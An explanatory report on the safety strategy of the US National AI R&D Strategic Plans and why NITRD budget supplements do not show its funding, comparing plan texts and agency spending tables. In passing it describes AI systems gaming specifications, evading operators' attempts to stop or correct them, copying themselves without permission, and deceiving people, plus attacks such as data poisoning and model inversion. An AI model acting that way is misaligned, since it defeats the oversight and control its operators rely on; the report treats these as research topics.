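# Federal spending on the safety strategy of the US National AI Research and Development Strategic Plans, and why budget reports do not show it

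## The research plans and the budget reports

The three National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plans, from 2016, 2019 and 2023, set out the kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) research the United States government wants its agencies to fund. Each plan is built around a numbered list of research priorities, called strategies. Strategy 4 is titled "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems" in all three.

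A second series of documents covers federal spending. Agencies coordinate their computing research through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), and Congress receives an annual report on what they spend on it. The report is usually called the budget supplement because it accompanies the President's budget request. Its tables divide the money by agency and by subject, such as AI or robotics. The supplements for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 give no amount for the safety strategy or any other strategy, so the main federal report on computing research spending does not show how much the government spends on research it has listed as a national priority since 2016.

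### Who writes them

Both series come from the part of the White House that handles science policy. The National Science and Technology Council coordinates science and technology policy across the executive branch and prepares research strategies that involve several agencies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), created by a 1976 law, manages the Council. OSTP also advises the President on science and helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget, review agencies' research spending. The Council describes these roles at the front of its latest budget supplement, the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026).

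The Council is divided into committees and then subcommittees, one of which is for NITRD. A National Coordination Office supports the NITRD subcommittee and its interagency working groups. The working group on AI is involved in both the research plans and the budget reports. According to the Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), the group coordinates federal AI research and reports investments to the AI category of the budget supplement.

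The NITRD subcommittee, which publishes the budget supplements, was also directed to write the first strategic plan, so unfamiliarity with the plans cannot explain the missing figure. On May 3, 2016, the Obama administration announced a new National Science and Technology Council subcommittee on machine learning and AI. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* records that on June 15 this subcommittee directed the NITRD subcommittee to write a plan. An Artificial Intelligence Task Force did the work, and the Council sent out the result with a covering letter dated October 13. The NITRD subcommittee released the FY2025 budget supplement (NITRD, 2024) jointly with the machine learning subcommittee and the FY2026 supplement on its own.

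### What the plans list

The first plan had seven strategies. The 2019 plan added an eighth and the 2023 plan a ninth.

| No. | Strategy | In the plans since |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make long-term investments in AI research | 2016 |
| 2 | Develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration | 2016 |
| 3 | Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI | 2016 |
| 4 | Ensure the safety and security of AI systems | 2016 |
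| 5 | Develop shared public datasets and environments for AI training and testing | 2016 |
| 6 | Measure and evaluate AI technologies through standards and benchmarks | 2016 |
| 7 | Better understand the national AI research workforce needs | 2016 |
| 8 | Expand public-private partnerships to accelerate advances in AI | 2019 |
| 9 | Establish a principled and coordinated approach to international collaboration in AI research | 2023 |

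The list of strategies has changed little. Healthcare IT News reported in *White House emphasizes AI in updated R&D strategy* that seven of the eight priorities of 2019 were unchanged from 2016. NITRD described the 2019 strategies as still broadly valid when it announced the *2023 Update* (2023). Three administrations, from both parties, thus kept the safety strategy under the same number and title, which would have made it easy to track.

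The plans do not commit any funding. When the first plan came out, Federal News Network reported that it set no agendas for individual agencies. Agencies were to pursue its priorities as far as their missions, capabilities, legal authorities and budgets allowed, so that the government's research as a whole would fit the plan. The plan closed by recommending that agencies develop an implementation framework to help coordinate their AI investments with Strategies 1 to 6, so the list of priorities was evidently not expected to direct spending by itself. NITRD, introducing *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), described that update as defining "the priority areas for Federal investments in AI R&D", but Congress and the agencies still decided how much to invest.

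### Fiscal years and the stages of a budget figure

The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2026 began in October 2025. Each year's budget takes much longer than a year to make. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the process for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency within the Department of Commerce. NIST sends its request to the department, which sends its own to OMB. The President then sends Congress a budget for the whole government, the House and the Senate work through it, and the appropriations become law. Work on several years' budgets overlaps. On the NIST timeline for 2026, the executive branch is reviewing a spending plan for FY2026 while Congress works on the FY2027 budget and the administration starts on the one for FY2028.

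A figure for "AI research in FY2026" can accordingly mean different things, depending on its stage:

- **Request** (the FY2026 supplement has "proposed"): what the President asks Congress to provide.
- **Enacted**: what Congress has appropriated.
- **Estimated**: what agencies project for the year. In the FY2026 supplement, the estimates for FY2025 rest on enacted appropriations.
- **Actual**: the final figure. In the same supplement this means final budget authority, the legal power to commit money, which is still a step short of cash paid out.

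The tables put figures from different budget stages side by side. Under the heading of AI, the National Science and Technology Council lists $550 million for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in FY2024 (actual), $549.4 million in FY2025 (estimated) and $412.0 million in FY2026 (proposed). The drop of a quarter in the last year is therefore only a proposed cut. Congress rejected the President's proposed cuts to NSF and funded the agency at about its FY2025 level, according to a budget summary from George Mason University. Only a later supplement can show what happened to the AI part of NSF's budget.

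Figures for each fiscal year normally appear in three supplements, first as a request, then as an enacted or estimated amount, and finally as an actual amount. The actual figures for FY2024, which ended in September 2024, came out in the FY2026 supplement in May 2026. By then FY2026 was in its eighth month, and NSF had already published its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). Even if the supplement had included a column for the safety strategy, it would have reached Congress too late to influence the FY2026 request.

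### Sorting money by purpose and by subject

Suppose an agency pays a university group to test whether a self-driving car still recognizes a stop sign that someone has altered to fool it. The purpose of this research is safety, but its subject could be classified as AI, robotics, cybersecurity or the study of computers that control physical machinery, depending on the project's emphasis. Knowing a project's subject does not tell you its purpose, or the reverse. Similarly, a city that records its spending on roads, schools and parks cannot tell from those totals how much it spent on wheelchair access.

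The budget supplement groups research by subject, while the strategic plans group it mostly by what it is meant to achieve. The FY2026 supplement has 12 categories, called program component areas ("program areas" for short), which it describes as the "major subject areas" of federal computing research. The distinction has exceptions: one program area covers education and workforce, much like Strategy 7, and a strategy for shared datasets is arguably about a subject. Safety research, though, can fall under several program areas, each of which also includes research with other aims.

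NIST is one of the first places anyone would look for federal money for AI safety. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests the most advanced American and foreign models. The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's background paper for a hearing. The FY2026 supplement lists a request of $201.8 million for NIST, including $82.4 million for cybersecurity and privacy, $47.8 million for AI, $14.0 million for communication networks and $9.1 million for robotics. The table lists amounts as small as $2.2 million, for software quality, but has no cell for the safety strategy or the center. Some of the money for AI and for cybersecurity and privacy may well pay for safety research, but the row does not show how much.

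The same holds for the government as a whole. The National Science and Technology Council's supplement divides a request of $7,832.1 million among 20 agencies and parts of agencies, with an amount or a dash for each in every program area. The AI program area gets $1,834.0 million. Another table lists $988.8 million of AI-related work in the other areas, bringing the AI total to just over $2.8 billion. The closest match to the safety strategy is a short paragraph on the "security and resilience of AI systems", one of several themes under the AI program area, and it gives no amount. The supplement does not mention the strategic plans. The policy document it cites for its AI spending is the AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025.

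### The documents in order

- **October 2016:** the first strategic plan, with seven strategies.
- **June 2019:** the second plan, with eight.
- **September 10, 2019:** the budget supplement for FY2020, the year in which NITRD added AI as a program area. The government's regular AI budget figures start here.
- **November 2019:** NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, an account of agencies' AI research under the eight strategies of the 2019 plan.
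- **May 23, 2023:** the third plan, with nine strategies.
- **2024:** a second progress report, for 2020–2024.
- **November 27, 2024:** the budget supplement for FY2025.
- **April 29, 2025:** a request for public comments on a new plan, with a deadline of May 29.
- **July 23, 2025:** the AI Action Plan.
- **May 2026:** the budget supplement for FY2026.

The request for comments was the first step toward replacing the 2023 plan. The National Coordination Office issued it for OSTP, and its title, NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence...* (2025), indicates that the new plan was meant for the same year. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) again called for a new strategic plan, led by OSTP. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, identified some likely priorities for the new plan from the Action Plan, including advances in interpretability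 (understanding how AI systems work), control (keeping them under human control) and robustness (making them withstand attack). A successor could therefore keep much of the safety strategy's content even if it dropped the strategy's number and title.

No successor seems to have appeared by late November 2026, although the evidence is indirect. The Director of OSTP issued the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) in August 2026, but that document meets a separate requirement in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and covers technology for defense and homeland security, with AI as one of fifteen areas. On August 20, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan, presumably the successor. The ten most recent items on OSTP's White House news page, in a copy from November 25, include no such plan,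 but they also omit the August strategy, which weakens this evidence.

A new plan might also be hard to recognize. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official correspondence and other non-statutory documents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Searching for both terms would reduce the chance of missing the plan.

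As of July 2026, NITRD's list of budget supplements had none for FY2027, but the list ends at FY2025 and also lacks the published FY2026 edition, so it doesn't show whether an FY2027 supplement exists. Past release dates are a better guide. The supplements for FY2019 to FY2025 on the list came out between August and December, while the FY2026 supplement came out a full year after the President's request. If the FY2027 supplement takes as long, Congress will have the first official AI figures for FY2027 around April 2027.

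## What the safety strategy covers

Anyone adding up spending on Strategy 4 first has to decide which research belongs to it. The strategy's title has stayed the same since 2016, but the government rewrote its text in 2023 and moved some of the research to other strategies. The strategies also overlap, so one project can fit several.

### The 2016 text

The NITRD task force opened Strategy 4 of the first plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, by stating that before an AI system goes into widespread use, there should be assurance that it will work safely, securely and "in a controlled manner". The task force gave four reasons why this is hard, citing a 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems. Many AI systems work in surroundings too varied to test completely. Some keep learning after release and may start behaving in ways their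 designers cannot predict. Programmers struggle to translate human goals into instructions, so a system may pursue a goal nobody intended ("goal misspecification" in the plan). People also respond to the same system in different ways, which can affect how safe it is.

The task force grouped the research under five headings:

- "Improving explainability and transparency" concerns systems that can give reasons for their results. A doctor may need such reasons to justify a diagnosis, but deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, rarely provides them.
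- "Building trust" concerns reliable systems whose workings users can see and which let users take back control.
- "Enhancing verification and validation" concerns checks that a system meets its formal specifications (verification) and that it meets its users' needs in practice (validation). It also includes systems that diagnose and repair their own faults.
- "Securing against attacks" concerns people who tamper with training data or algorithms, or who alter an object so that an AI system fails to recognize it.
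- "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment" concerns systems that might one day make substantial changes to their own software.

The task force asked for long-term research on systems that check their own behavior against their designers' original goals, and on ways to confine a system while people evaluate it. It also asked for methods of inferring what users value, and for value frameworks that provably survive a system's changes to itself.

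### What the 2019 update added

The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of the heads of the main agencies that fund AI research, wrote the second plan. It had asked the public for comments, and none called for removing a strategy. The committee kept the 2016 text of Strategy 4 almost word for word and added a new passage before it, "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems".

Most of the passage added in the 2019 edition of *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* is about attacks that can make AI systems "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing". Attackers can disguise an input so that the system misreads it, corrupt the data it learns from (data poisoning), or use a trained model to recover private information from its training data (model inversion). The committee wrote that technical solutions "remain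 elusive" and called for algorithms with provable guarantees against whole classes of attackers.

Two other additions widened the strategy. The committee wanted safety and security considered at every stage of a system's life, from design to monitoring in use, so the strategy would cover research on monitoring released systems as well as on building them. It also called for ways to contain AI, and for metrics, control frameworks and benchmarks to assess "the safety of increasingly powerful systems". The 2016 strategy had discussed the control of highly capable AI mainly under its last heading, as a problem for the distant future.

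### The 2023 rewrite

The government received more than 60 public responses for the third plan, and most raised issues from Strategy 3 (ethical, legal and societal implications) or Strategy 4. The Select Committee nevertheless cut Strategy 4 from about four pages to two and replaced its five headings with "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI".

| Topic | 2016 | Additions in 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
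| Explainability | Separate heading | Warning that complexity may make decisions harder to explain | Passing mentions; main discussion now in Strategy 3 |
| Trust | Separate heading | Trustworthiness as the theme of the new passage | Main discussion now in Strategy 2 |
| Verification and validation | Separate heading; self-diagnosis and self-repair | New techniques for testing and formal verification | No heading; formal verification and testing of systems with many parts |
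| Defense against attack | Separate heading | Model inversion, evasion of detection, provable guarantees | One of two headings; red teaming and supply chains are new |
| Long-term safety | Separate heading; four lines of research | Containment; metrics for more powerful systems | One paragraph naming risks, with no specific research program |

The third plan is also the first to define Strategy 4's two main terms. The National Science and Technology Council took the definitions from a workshop report. Safety means "mitigating against a system producing new harm", and security means monitoring a system's integrity. Both definitions are loose. For instance, monitoring does not obviously include preventing an attack, although the strategy also covers research on prevention.

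Coverage of explainability shrank the most. Strategy 4 mentions it only in references to testing systems that are "not fully explainable" and to trade-offs between interpretability and accuracy. Verification and validation no longer has its own heading, but much of its content remains. The committee said the key question was how much testing is enough before deploying a system that is unpredictable or hard to explain. It wanted new programming languages and compilers, formal proofs of safety, and tests of large systems in which AI is only one component. It also wanted more researchers to have access to the largest models, because few groups could afford the infrastructure to develop and run them.

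The section on attacks gained two topics, red teaming and supply-chain research. In red teaming, trusted people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Supply-chain research deals with the danger that someone could compromise the few software tools most AI developers depend on.

The change to long-term safety is harder to characterize, because the third plan names long-term risks more explicitly but drops the research that the 2016 task force had proposed, including value learning and confinement. The committee listed "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", which Strategy 4 had not explicitly mentioned before. It also listed the risk of AI becoming deeply entangled in daily life, and "specification gaming", in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task they were supposed to measure. The committee wrote only that these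 risks are hard to quantify and "need additional research". An official could have matched a project on value learning to the wording of the first two plans, but under the third would have to judge whether the project reduces one of the listed risks.

### Three aims under one title

In all three versions of the plan, Strategy 4 combines research on preventing accidents and unintended behavior, protecting AI systems from attackers, and keeping control of more capable systems.

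A delivery robot trained to finish its route quickly might learn to cut across a playground, which is dangerous even though nobody intended it. If a rival company slips false examples into the robot's training data so that it hits parked cars, the danger comes from an attacker. Control becomes a separate problem when a system can get around its operators' attempts to stop or correct it. A delivery robot is unlikely to do that, but a future system that can rewrite its own software might.

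The plans do not separate these aims. The 2023 committee placed specification gaming among the long-term risks, although the robot on the playground is a simple case of it. It put metrics for "goal alignment" under "Securing AI", although a system can have the wrong goal without an attacker. Some research also serves several aims. For example, a proof that a system will always stay within certain limits would help against both accidents and attacks.

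A single total for Strategy 4 could therefore mislead, because it would be the same whether most of the money went to protecting AI systems from attackers or to controlling more capable systems. Most of it may have gone to protection from attackers, since all three research programs named in the 2019 plan's list of recent agency work under the strategy dealt with attacks. But the list was short and only illustrative, so it does not establish how agencies divided their money.

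### Where other strategies overlap

No version of Strategy 4 has a rule for assigning a project to one strategy when several fit. The 2023 committee cross-referenced the strategies freely and described standards, the subject of Strategy 6, as critical to safe and secure AI.

Safety research is especially hard to separate from fundamental research for large general-purpose models. Under Strategy 1, the 2023 plan includes research on these models' reliability, their resistance to adversarial attacks and the safeguards designers should build into them. Most of that passage could also go under Strategy 4. Strategy 1 also covers theoretical work on what AI systems can and cannot do, partly because the committee considered this knowledge important for using them safely.

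Strategy 2, on human-AI collaboration, overlaps with the aim of keeping control. It includes research on how people oversee AI systems, when people and machines should hand control to each other, and how to record and study failures. The committee warned in Strategy 2 that keeping a "human in the loop" does not always catch errors. A study of why human supervisors miss a system's mistakes would fit both Strategy 2 and Strategy 4, which calls for "safe human-machine interactions".

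The safety strategy, Strategy 4, has overlapped with the ethics strategy, Strategy 3, since the first plan in 2016. Under Strategy 3, that plan describes a design in which one program does the work and a separate monitor checks whether its actions are legal and ethical. Under Strategy 4, it calls for architectures that monitor whether a system's behavior still matches its designers' goals. An engineer could build much the same monitor for either purpose. The task force also discussed, under Strategy 3, the view that safety engineering is a better approach than teaching machines ethics.

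Strategy 6 covers the tools for measuring safety and security. In 2023 these included standards, audits of AI systems, and places to test them. Any safety test can belong to both Strategy 4 and Strategy 6, because Strategy 4 is organized by purpose and Strategy 6 by method.

### Three test cases

The overlaps are easier to judge with particular projects.

Suppose a university team studies how a language model internally represents the difference between true and false statements, a kind of research called interpretability. In 2016 and 2019 the project would have fitted the explainability heading of Strategy 4, although that heading is mostly about giving reasons to users. It could also have fitted Strategy 3, because one goal of the plans was to let people inspect AI decisions for bias.

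In the 2023 plan, the closest match for research on how models work internally is in Strategy 1, where the committee wanted a better understanding of "how deep networks construct effective representations". Strategy 3 uses "interpretability" to mean that users can make sense of a system's behavior in context, which requires research on communication as well as computing. Research on a model's internal workings fits well under Strategy 4 only if the team is trying to make the model safer, for example by detecting when it is about to deceive someone. The plan does include methods for evaluating and monitoring AI "that are focused on safety".

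A benchmark for dangerous capabilities might test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it can copy itself to another computer without permission. Any benchmark clearly fits under Strategy 6, and the 2023 committee wanted the government to collect independent researchers' evaluations into a catalog of approved tests. The benchmark could also fall under Strategy 4, which since 2019 has included benchmarks for the safety of more powerful systems or, in the 2023 version, testing before deployment.

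However, one half of the benchmark fits Strategy 4 better than the other. A model copying itself without permission is a control problem, which belongs with the long-term risks in Strategy 4. Using a model to make a weapon is misuse, which the 2023 plan addresses mainly outside Strategy 4. The summary of Strategy 2 includes reducing the risk of "human misuse", and Strategy 3 includes a call for research to counter malicious uses, such as deepfakes and social media manipulation. The definition of safety as preventing "new harm" is broad enough to cover weapons, but Strategy 4 does not develop this point.

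The last project is a study of a hospital's prediction software that underestimates how ill some groups of patients are. It fits best under Strategy 3, since fairness has been one of that strategy's main subjects from the start. It could also fall under Strategy 4, because in 2023 the committee listed "bias, accuracy, and functionality" among the safety and security concerns about large models. Strategy 1 mentions harmful biases in generative AI, and Strategy 6 includes measures of unintended bias. The definition of safety includes the word "new", so a literal reader could deny that the software has produced new harm if it only repeats an inequality that already existed in the hospital.

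An official using the 2023 plan could reasonably put all three projects under Strategy 4, or none of them. Two agencies doing identical research could therefore report very different amounts of safety spending without either making an error.

### The wording since 2023

The FY2026 budget supplement seems to take its description of AI research from the strategic plans, though it does not mention them. The National Science and Technology Council lists six focus areas under the AI program area, in the same order as the strategies: next-generation research (Strategy 1), human-AI collaboration (2), security and resilience (4), datasets and testing resources (5), standards and benchmarks (6), and partnerships (8, including the international work of 9).

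The 2023 plan and the supplement use nearly identical wording in places. Both describe the first item as advancing "foundational AI capabilities such as perception, representation, learning". The plan also mentions measuring and managing the risks of generative AI, while the supplement instead mentions making AI "more efficient and robust".

The list omits workforce research (Strategy 7), which has its own program area, and ethical, legal and societal implications (Strategy 3). The study of the hospital software therefore has no obvious place among the six focus areas. The closest wording is under human-AI collaboration, which describes research that "mitigates AI technology risks".

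The heading that corresponds to Strategy 4 is now "Security and resilience of AI systems", and the description of the AI program area does not use the word "safety". The omission was probably deliberate, because the word had already been removed from the name of NIST's AI Safety Institute.

The research changed less than the heading suggests. The focus area includes "strengthening the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems". The FY2026 supplement doesn't define the last two terms, but controllability presumably means that people can stop or correct a system, and steerability that they can direct what it does. The supplement puts interpretability back in the counterpart to Strategy 4, after the 2023 plan had discussed it mostly elsewhere, and gives control more prominence than the 2023 plan did. But controllability and steerability could also describe ordinary product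 development, such as making a chatbot follow instructions more closely, and the paragraph does not mention existential risk or testing before deployment.

The rest of the focus area concerns attacks. It includes reducing the danger from exposed data and manipulated models, which Strategy 4 already covered. It also includes "countering AI-driven cyber threats", which means protecting other computers from AI rather than protecting AI systems.

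The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a likely source for the new wording. Interpretability and control, two of the research priorities that the American Institute of Physics picked out in the plan, reappear in the supplement, and "resilience" is close to robustness. The supplement adds only steerability. Until a new strategic plan appears, the two-sentence focus area is the closest thing to an updated Strategy 4.

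### A narrow and a broad definition

Any estimate of safety spending needs a definition that does not change whenever the government changes its vocabulary. The three plans support two:

- **Narrow definition:** research whose main purpose is to prevent AI systems from causing harm through accidents or unintended behavior, to protect them from attackers, or to keep more capable systems under human control.
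- **Broad definition:** everything in the narrow definition, plus research with another main purpose that the text of Strategy 4 covers in at least one of the three plans.

The study of the language model meets the narrow definition if the team wants to detect deception or other unintended behavior. If the team only wants to understand how neural networks work, the study meets the broad definition, because Strategy 4 included explainability in 2016 and 2019. The self-copying half of the benchmark meets the narrow definition because it tests whether people can keep control of a model. The weapons half meets only the broad definition because it tests the safety of powerful systems, mainly against misuse.

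The hospital study also meets only the broad definition if its main purpose is fairness. A study of a self-driving car that often fails to detect pedestrians with dark skin would also meet the narrower definition if its main purpose were to prevent collisions, even though the technical problem might be almost the same.

Both definitions exclude using AI to make something else safer. The 2016 task force blurred this distinction by using software that predicts faults in aircraft as an example of verification and validation. Such software can prevent accidents, but funding it does not make AI safer. Neither does funding AI that defends computer networks, unless the research is about making that AI itself safe or secure.

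The narrow definition is closer to what most people mean by AI safety and security, but it is harder to apply because someone has to decide each project's main purpose, and a title or list of technical keywords is often not enough to determine it. The broad definition requires fewer such decisions, but it also includes much research that its funders may never have thought of as safety work.

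## How spending is assigned to program areas

Agencies classify spending by a project's subject, while the narrow and broad definitions of safety research depend on a project's purpose or on the text of the safety strategy. Each agency decides which program component area each part of its computing research fits and reports the money there. Every dollar appears in only one area, so an agency's amounts for the 12 areas add up to its total.

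### Who decides the list

NITRD says the program areas are meant to make it easy to compare spending from year to year, but it changes the list fairly often. Robotics, previously part of two other areas, became a separate one in FY2017. AI got its own area in FY2020 and electronics in FY2022, which brought the number to 12. NITRD revised most of the definitions in FY2023.

Some changes to the list of program areas have political reasons. NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026) gives "changing Administration priorities" as one reason for revising the list. In its FY2020 budget request, NSF told Congress that the new AI area supported the administration's goal of leading the world in AI.

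### The instructions agencies receive

NITRD posts definitions of the areas for a budget cycle. Agencies then "map" their activities onto them, in the word that NITRD uses, and the National Coordination Office works with the agencies to prepare and publish the supplement. If agencies also receive a form or a more detailed guide, NITRD does not seem to have published it. The public instructions consist of a short definition of each area and five examples of how to separate AI from neighboring subjects. For FY2026, NITRD gave these:

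| Report under AI | Report under another area |
|---|---|
| General methods for machine vision | Robots, even if they use machine vision (robotics) |
| Algorithms for computational linguistics | The broad problem of human-machine interaction (human interaction) |
| Cybersecurity problems unique to AI, such as exploiting flaws in a system's goals | AI that supports cybersecurity research (cybersecurity and privacy) |
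| Chips optimized for neural networks | General research on neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, computing (high-capability computing) |
| Research that is primarily machine learning | The wider management and analysis of data (data management) |

For everything else, agencies are to choose the area "most specific to that activity". The FY2020 wording was "primary or most specific", and the primary area can differ from the most specific one. For example, research on why a self-driving car misreads an altered stop sign may be primarily about machine vision, which is AI, but its most specific area is arguably robotics.

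The robotics example also has a rule that autonomous systems existing only in software count as AI. Research on the delivery robot that learns to cut across a playground would therefore come under robotics, while research on a software agent that learns an equally dangerous shortcut would come under AI. The two projects could have the same purpose and use much the same methods.

The definition of the AI area follows the strategic plans more closely than the rest of the system does. In the version that agencies used for FY2026, NITRD listed the subjects of Strategies 1 to 6 in order: fundamental AI methods; human-AI collaboration; ethical, legal and societal implications; "ensuring safety and security"; datasets and test environments; and standards and benchmarks. The first definition, from FY2020, included none of these and mostly named techniques such as machine learning and computer vision.

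Agencies sorted their FY2026 figures using a definition that included safety, but the description in the supplement sent to Congress does not mention safety. The difference probably had little effect on the figures, because research on making AI safe counts as AI research under either wording.

On its page about AI investments, NITRD claims that its accounting "aligns AI R&D investments with the key strategies" of the 2019 plan. This is true only loosely, because the definition puts the subjects of six strategies into one program area, and the agency then reports a single amount for all of them.

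Comments on individual budget changes in the FY2025 supplement give some idea of how agencies apply the rules. The Department of Homeland Security requested a $16 million increase for "AI security and assurance", software assurance, data security and privacy, and reported it under cybersecurity and privacy. According to the third example in the table, some of the AI security work may have belonged under AI, but the department had combined it with work that did not belong there.

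Some spending figures also contain mistakes. NITRD (2024) attributed part of a $37.8 million increase in the Defense Department's spending on communication networks to an "oversight" by the Office of the Secretary of Defense during data collection.

### How AI got its own program area

In February 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". According to NITRD, the order required a standard way to account for AI research spending across the government. Until then, agencies had reported their AI research under whatever other program areas seemed to fit, so nobody could calculate the total from the NITRD tables. NITRD and the agencies responded by creating the AI program area and identifying the AI research that would stay in other areas.

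The first AI figures came out that September in the FY2020 supplement, which NITRD (2019) compiled from the agencies' budget requests. They covered only the FY2020 request. Civilian agencies requested $973.5 million, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. NITRD said the Defense Department's figures, including those of its research agency DARPA, "were not available".

Defense agencies did not release details of their AI budgets, but Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, put Defense Department investments at nearly $1 billion (Federal Budget IQ, 2019). The first official total, which omitted defense spending, may therefore have covered only about half of federal AI spending, although Kratsios's figure also included Project Maven and the Joint AI Center, whose spending may not all have been research.

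A year later the civilian request rose 54 percent to $1.5 billion, according to NITRD (2020). Of this, $912 million was for programs directly related to AI and the rest for AI work in other areas. NITRD warned on its *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* that these figures were comparable only with its other AI figures, because the scope and the reporting process were new.

Federal Budget IQ (2023) reported that the FY2023 supplement was the first to include all unclassified Defense Department programs, which made comparisons with earlier years difficult. The total request for computing research rose from $7.8 billion to $9.6 billion in the same budget cycle. In her covering letter to NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022), OSTP director Arati Prabhakar presented the increase as evidence of the administration's commitment to "robust, safe, secure, and privacy-preserving machine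 learning". Some of the increase probably came from counting more of the Defense Department's existing research.

NITRD's AI investments page still labels the figures "nondefense", although they have included defense spending for several years. The FY2024 total includes $346.6 million from DARPA and $367.9 million from the rest of the Defense Department.

A new category also gives officials a reason to describe existing work differently. Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* compared the Pentagon's budget requests for FY2019 and FY2020. Of 254 AI-related activities that continued between the two, more than 70 had no recognizable AI component in the first request but had AI descriptions in the second. Some of these projects may really have added machine learning to an existing tool. The comparison used Pentagon budget documents, so it does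 not show that anyone relabeled projects in NITRD's tables, but officials have the same incentive there.

### Core AI and the AI crosscut

The AI total has two parts. Core AI is the money in the AI program area, where AI is the main emphasis. The AI crosscut is the AI-related part of programs in the other 11 areas, such as the machine learning in a robotics program. The FY2026 supplement gives these amounts, in millions of dollars:

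| | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimated | FY2026 proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI crosscut | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| Total | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |
| Supplemental funds included in core AI | 78.3 | 104.9 | none |

Supplemental funds are money that Congress provides outside the regular annual appropriations. In FY2024, supplemental funds for core AI were $47.5 million for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and $30.8 million for NSF. In FY2025, they were $100 million for the Defense Department, listed in the supplement as the Department of War, and $4.9 million for the FDA. The crosscut for those two years also includes supplemental funds, but NITRD does not list them separately. The FY2026 figures include only the President's regular request, so they are not quite comparable with those for the other two years.

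NSF's figures for FY2024 show how the two parts fit together:

| Program area | All NSF spending ($ millions) | AI part ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 550.0 | 550.0 |
| Communication networks | 170.4 | 33.6 |
| Human interaction | 98.3 | 39.3 |
| Networked physical systems | 112.1 | 22.4 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 121.1 | 35.0 |
| Education and workforce | 106.2 | 9.4 |
| Electronics | 117.1 | none |
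| High-capability computing research | 180.2 | 18.0 |
| Computing infrastructure | 235.3 | 23.3 |
| Robotics | 52.6 | 26.3 |
| Data management | 201.5 | 60.5 |
| Software quality | 69.9 | 7.0 |
| Total | 2,014.7 | 824.9 |

The $550.0 million is core AI, and the other entries in the right-hand column add up to the crosscut, $274.9 million. None of the crosscut is in the AI area, so it can be added to core AI without counting any money twice. Adding it to NSF's total of $2,014.7 million would count it twice, because that total already includes it. For example, the $26.3 million of AI in robotics is part of the $52.6 million for robotics.

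The crosscut looks more like an estimate than a count of projects. NSF's AI amounts come to 50 percent of its robotics spending, 40 percent of human interaction, 30 percent of data management, 20 percent of networked physical systems, and 10 percent each of computing research and software quality. The first four percentages are the same in the FY2026 request. Individual grants are unlikely to add up to such round shares in several areas at once, so NSF probably applied a percentage to each area's total. The AI total therefore combines spending that agencies assigned to AI with spending that at least one large agency seems to have estimated by a rule of thumb.

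### The revision of the FY2024 figure

The AI total for a year can change a great deal after Congress has passed the budget. NITRD's November 2024 supplement gives an enacted amount of $2,977.5 million for FY2024, which had already ended by then. The May 2026 supplement gives the actual amount as $3,911.3 million, an increase of $933.8 million, or 31 percent.

Neither supplement has an explanation for the difference, but both have tables by agency. Comparing them shows where the increase occurred, in millions of dollars:

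| Agency | Enacted | Actual | Change in core AI | Change in crosscut | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, except its nuclear security agency | 183.3 | 407.5 | +133.9 | +90.3 | +224.2 |
| NSF | 602.6 | 824.9 | +149.9 | +72.4 | +222.3 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1,060.2 | 1,270.1 | −3.0 | +212.9 | +209.9 |
| Defense Department, except DARPA | 367.9 | 483.3 | +96.0 | +19.4 | +115.4 |
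| Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health | 50.6 | 135.6 | −23.4 | +108.4 | +85.0 |
| FDA | 38.6 | 86.3 | +47.7 | 0 | +47.7 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 10.0 | 47.0 | +37.0 | 0 | +37.0 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 28.0 | 60.0 | +32.0 | 0 | +32.0 |
| DARPA | 346.6 | 322.3 | −24.3 | 0 | −24.3 |
| Department of Agriculture | 138.1 | 108.8 | 0 | −29.3 | −29.3 |
| All others | 151.6 | 165.5 | +2.3 | +11.6 | +13.9 |
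| Total | 2,977.5 | 3,911.3 | +448.0 | +485.8 | +933.8 |

Both totals include the Defense Department and DARPA, although NITRD's page calls the lower figure nondefense. Together they account for only $91.1 million of the increase, so defense spending explains little of it.

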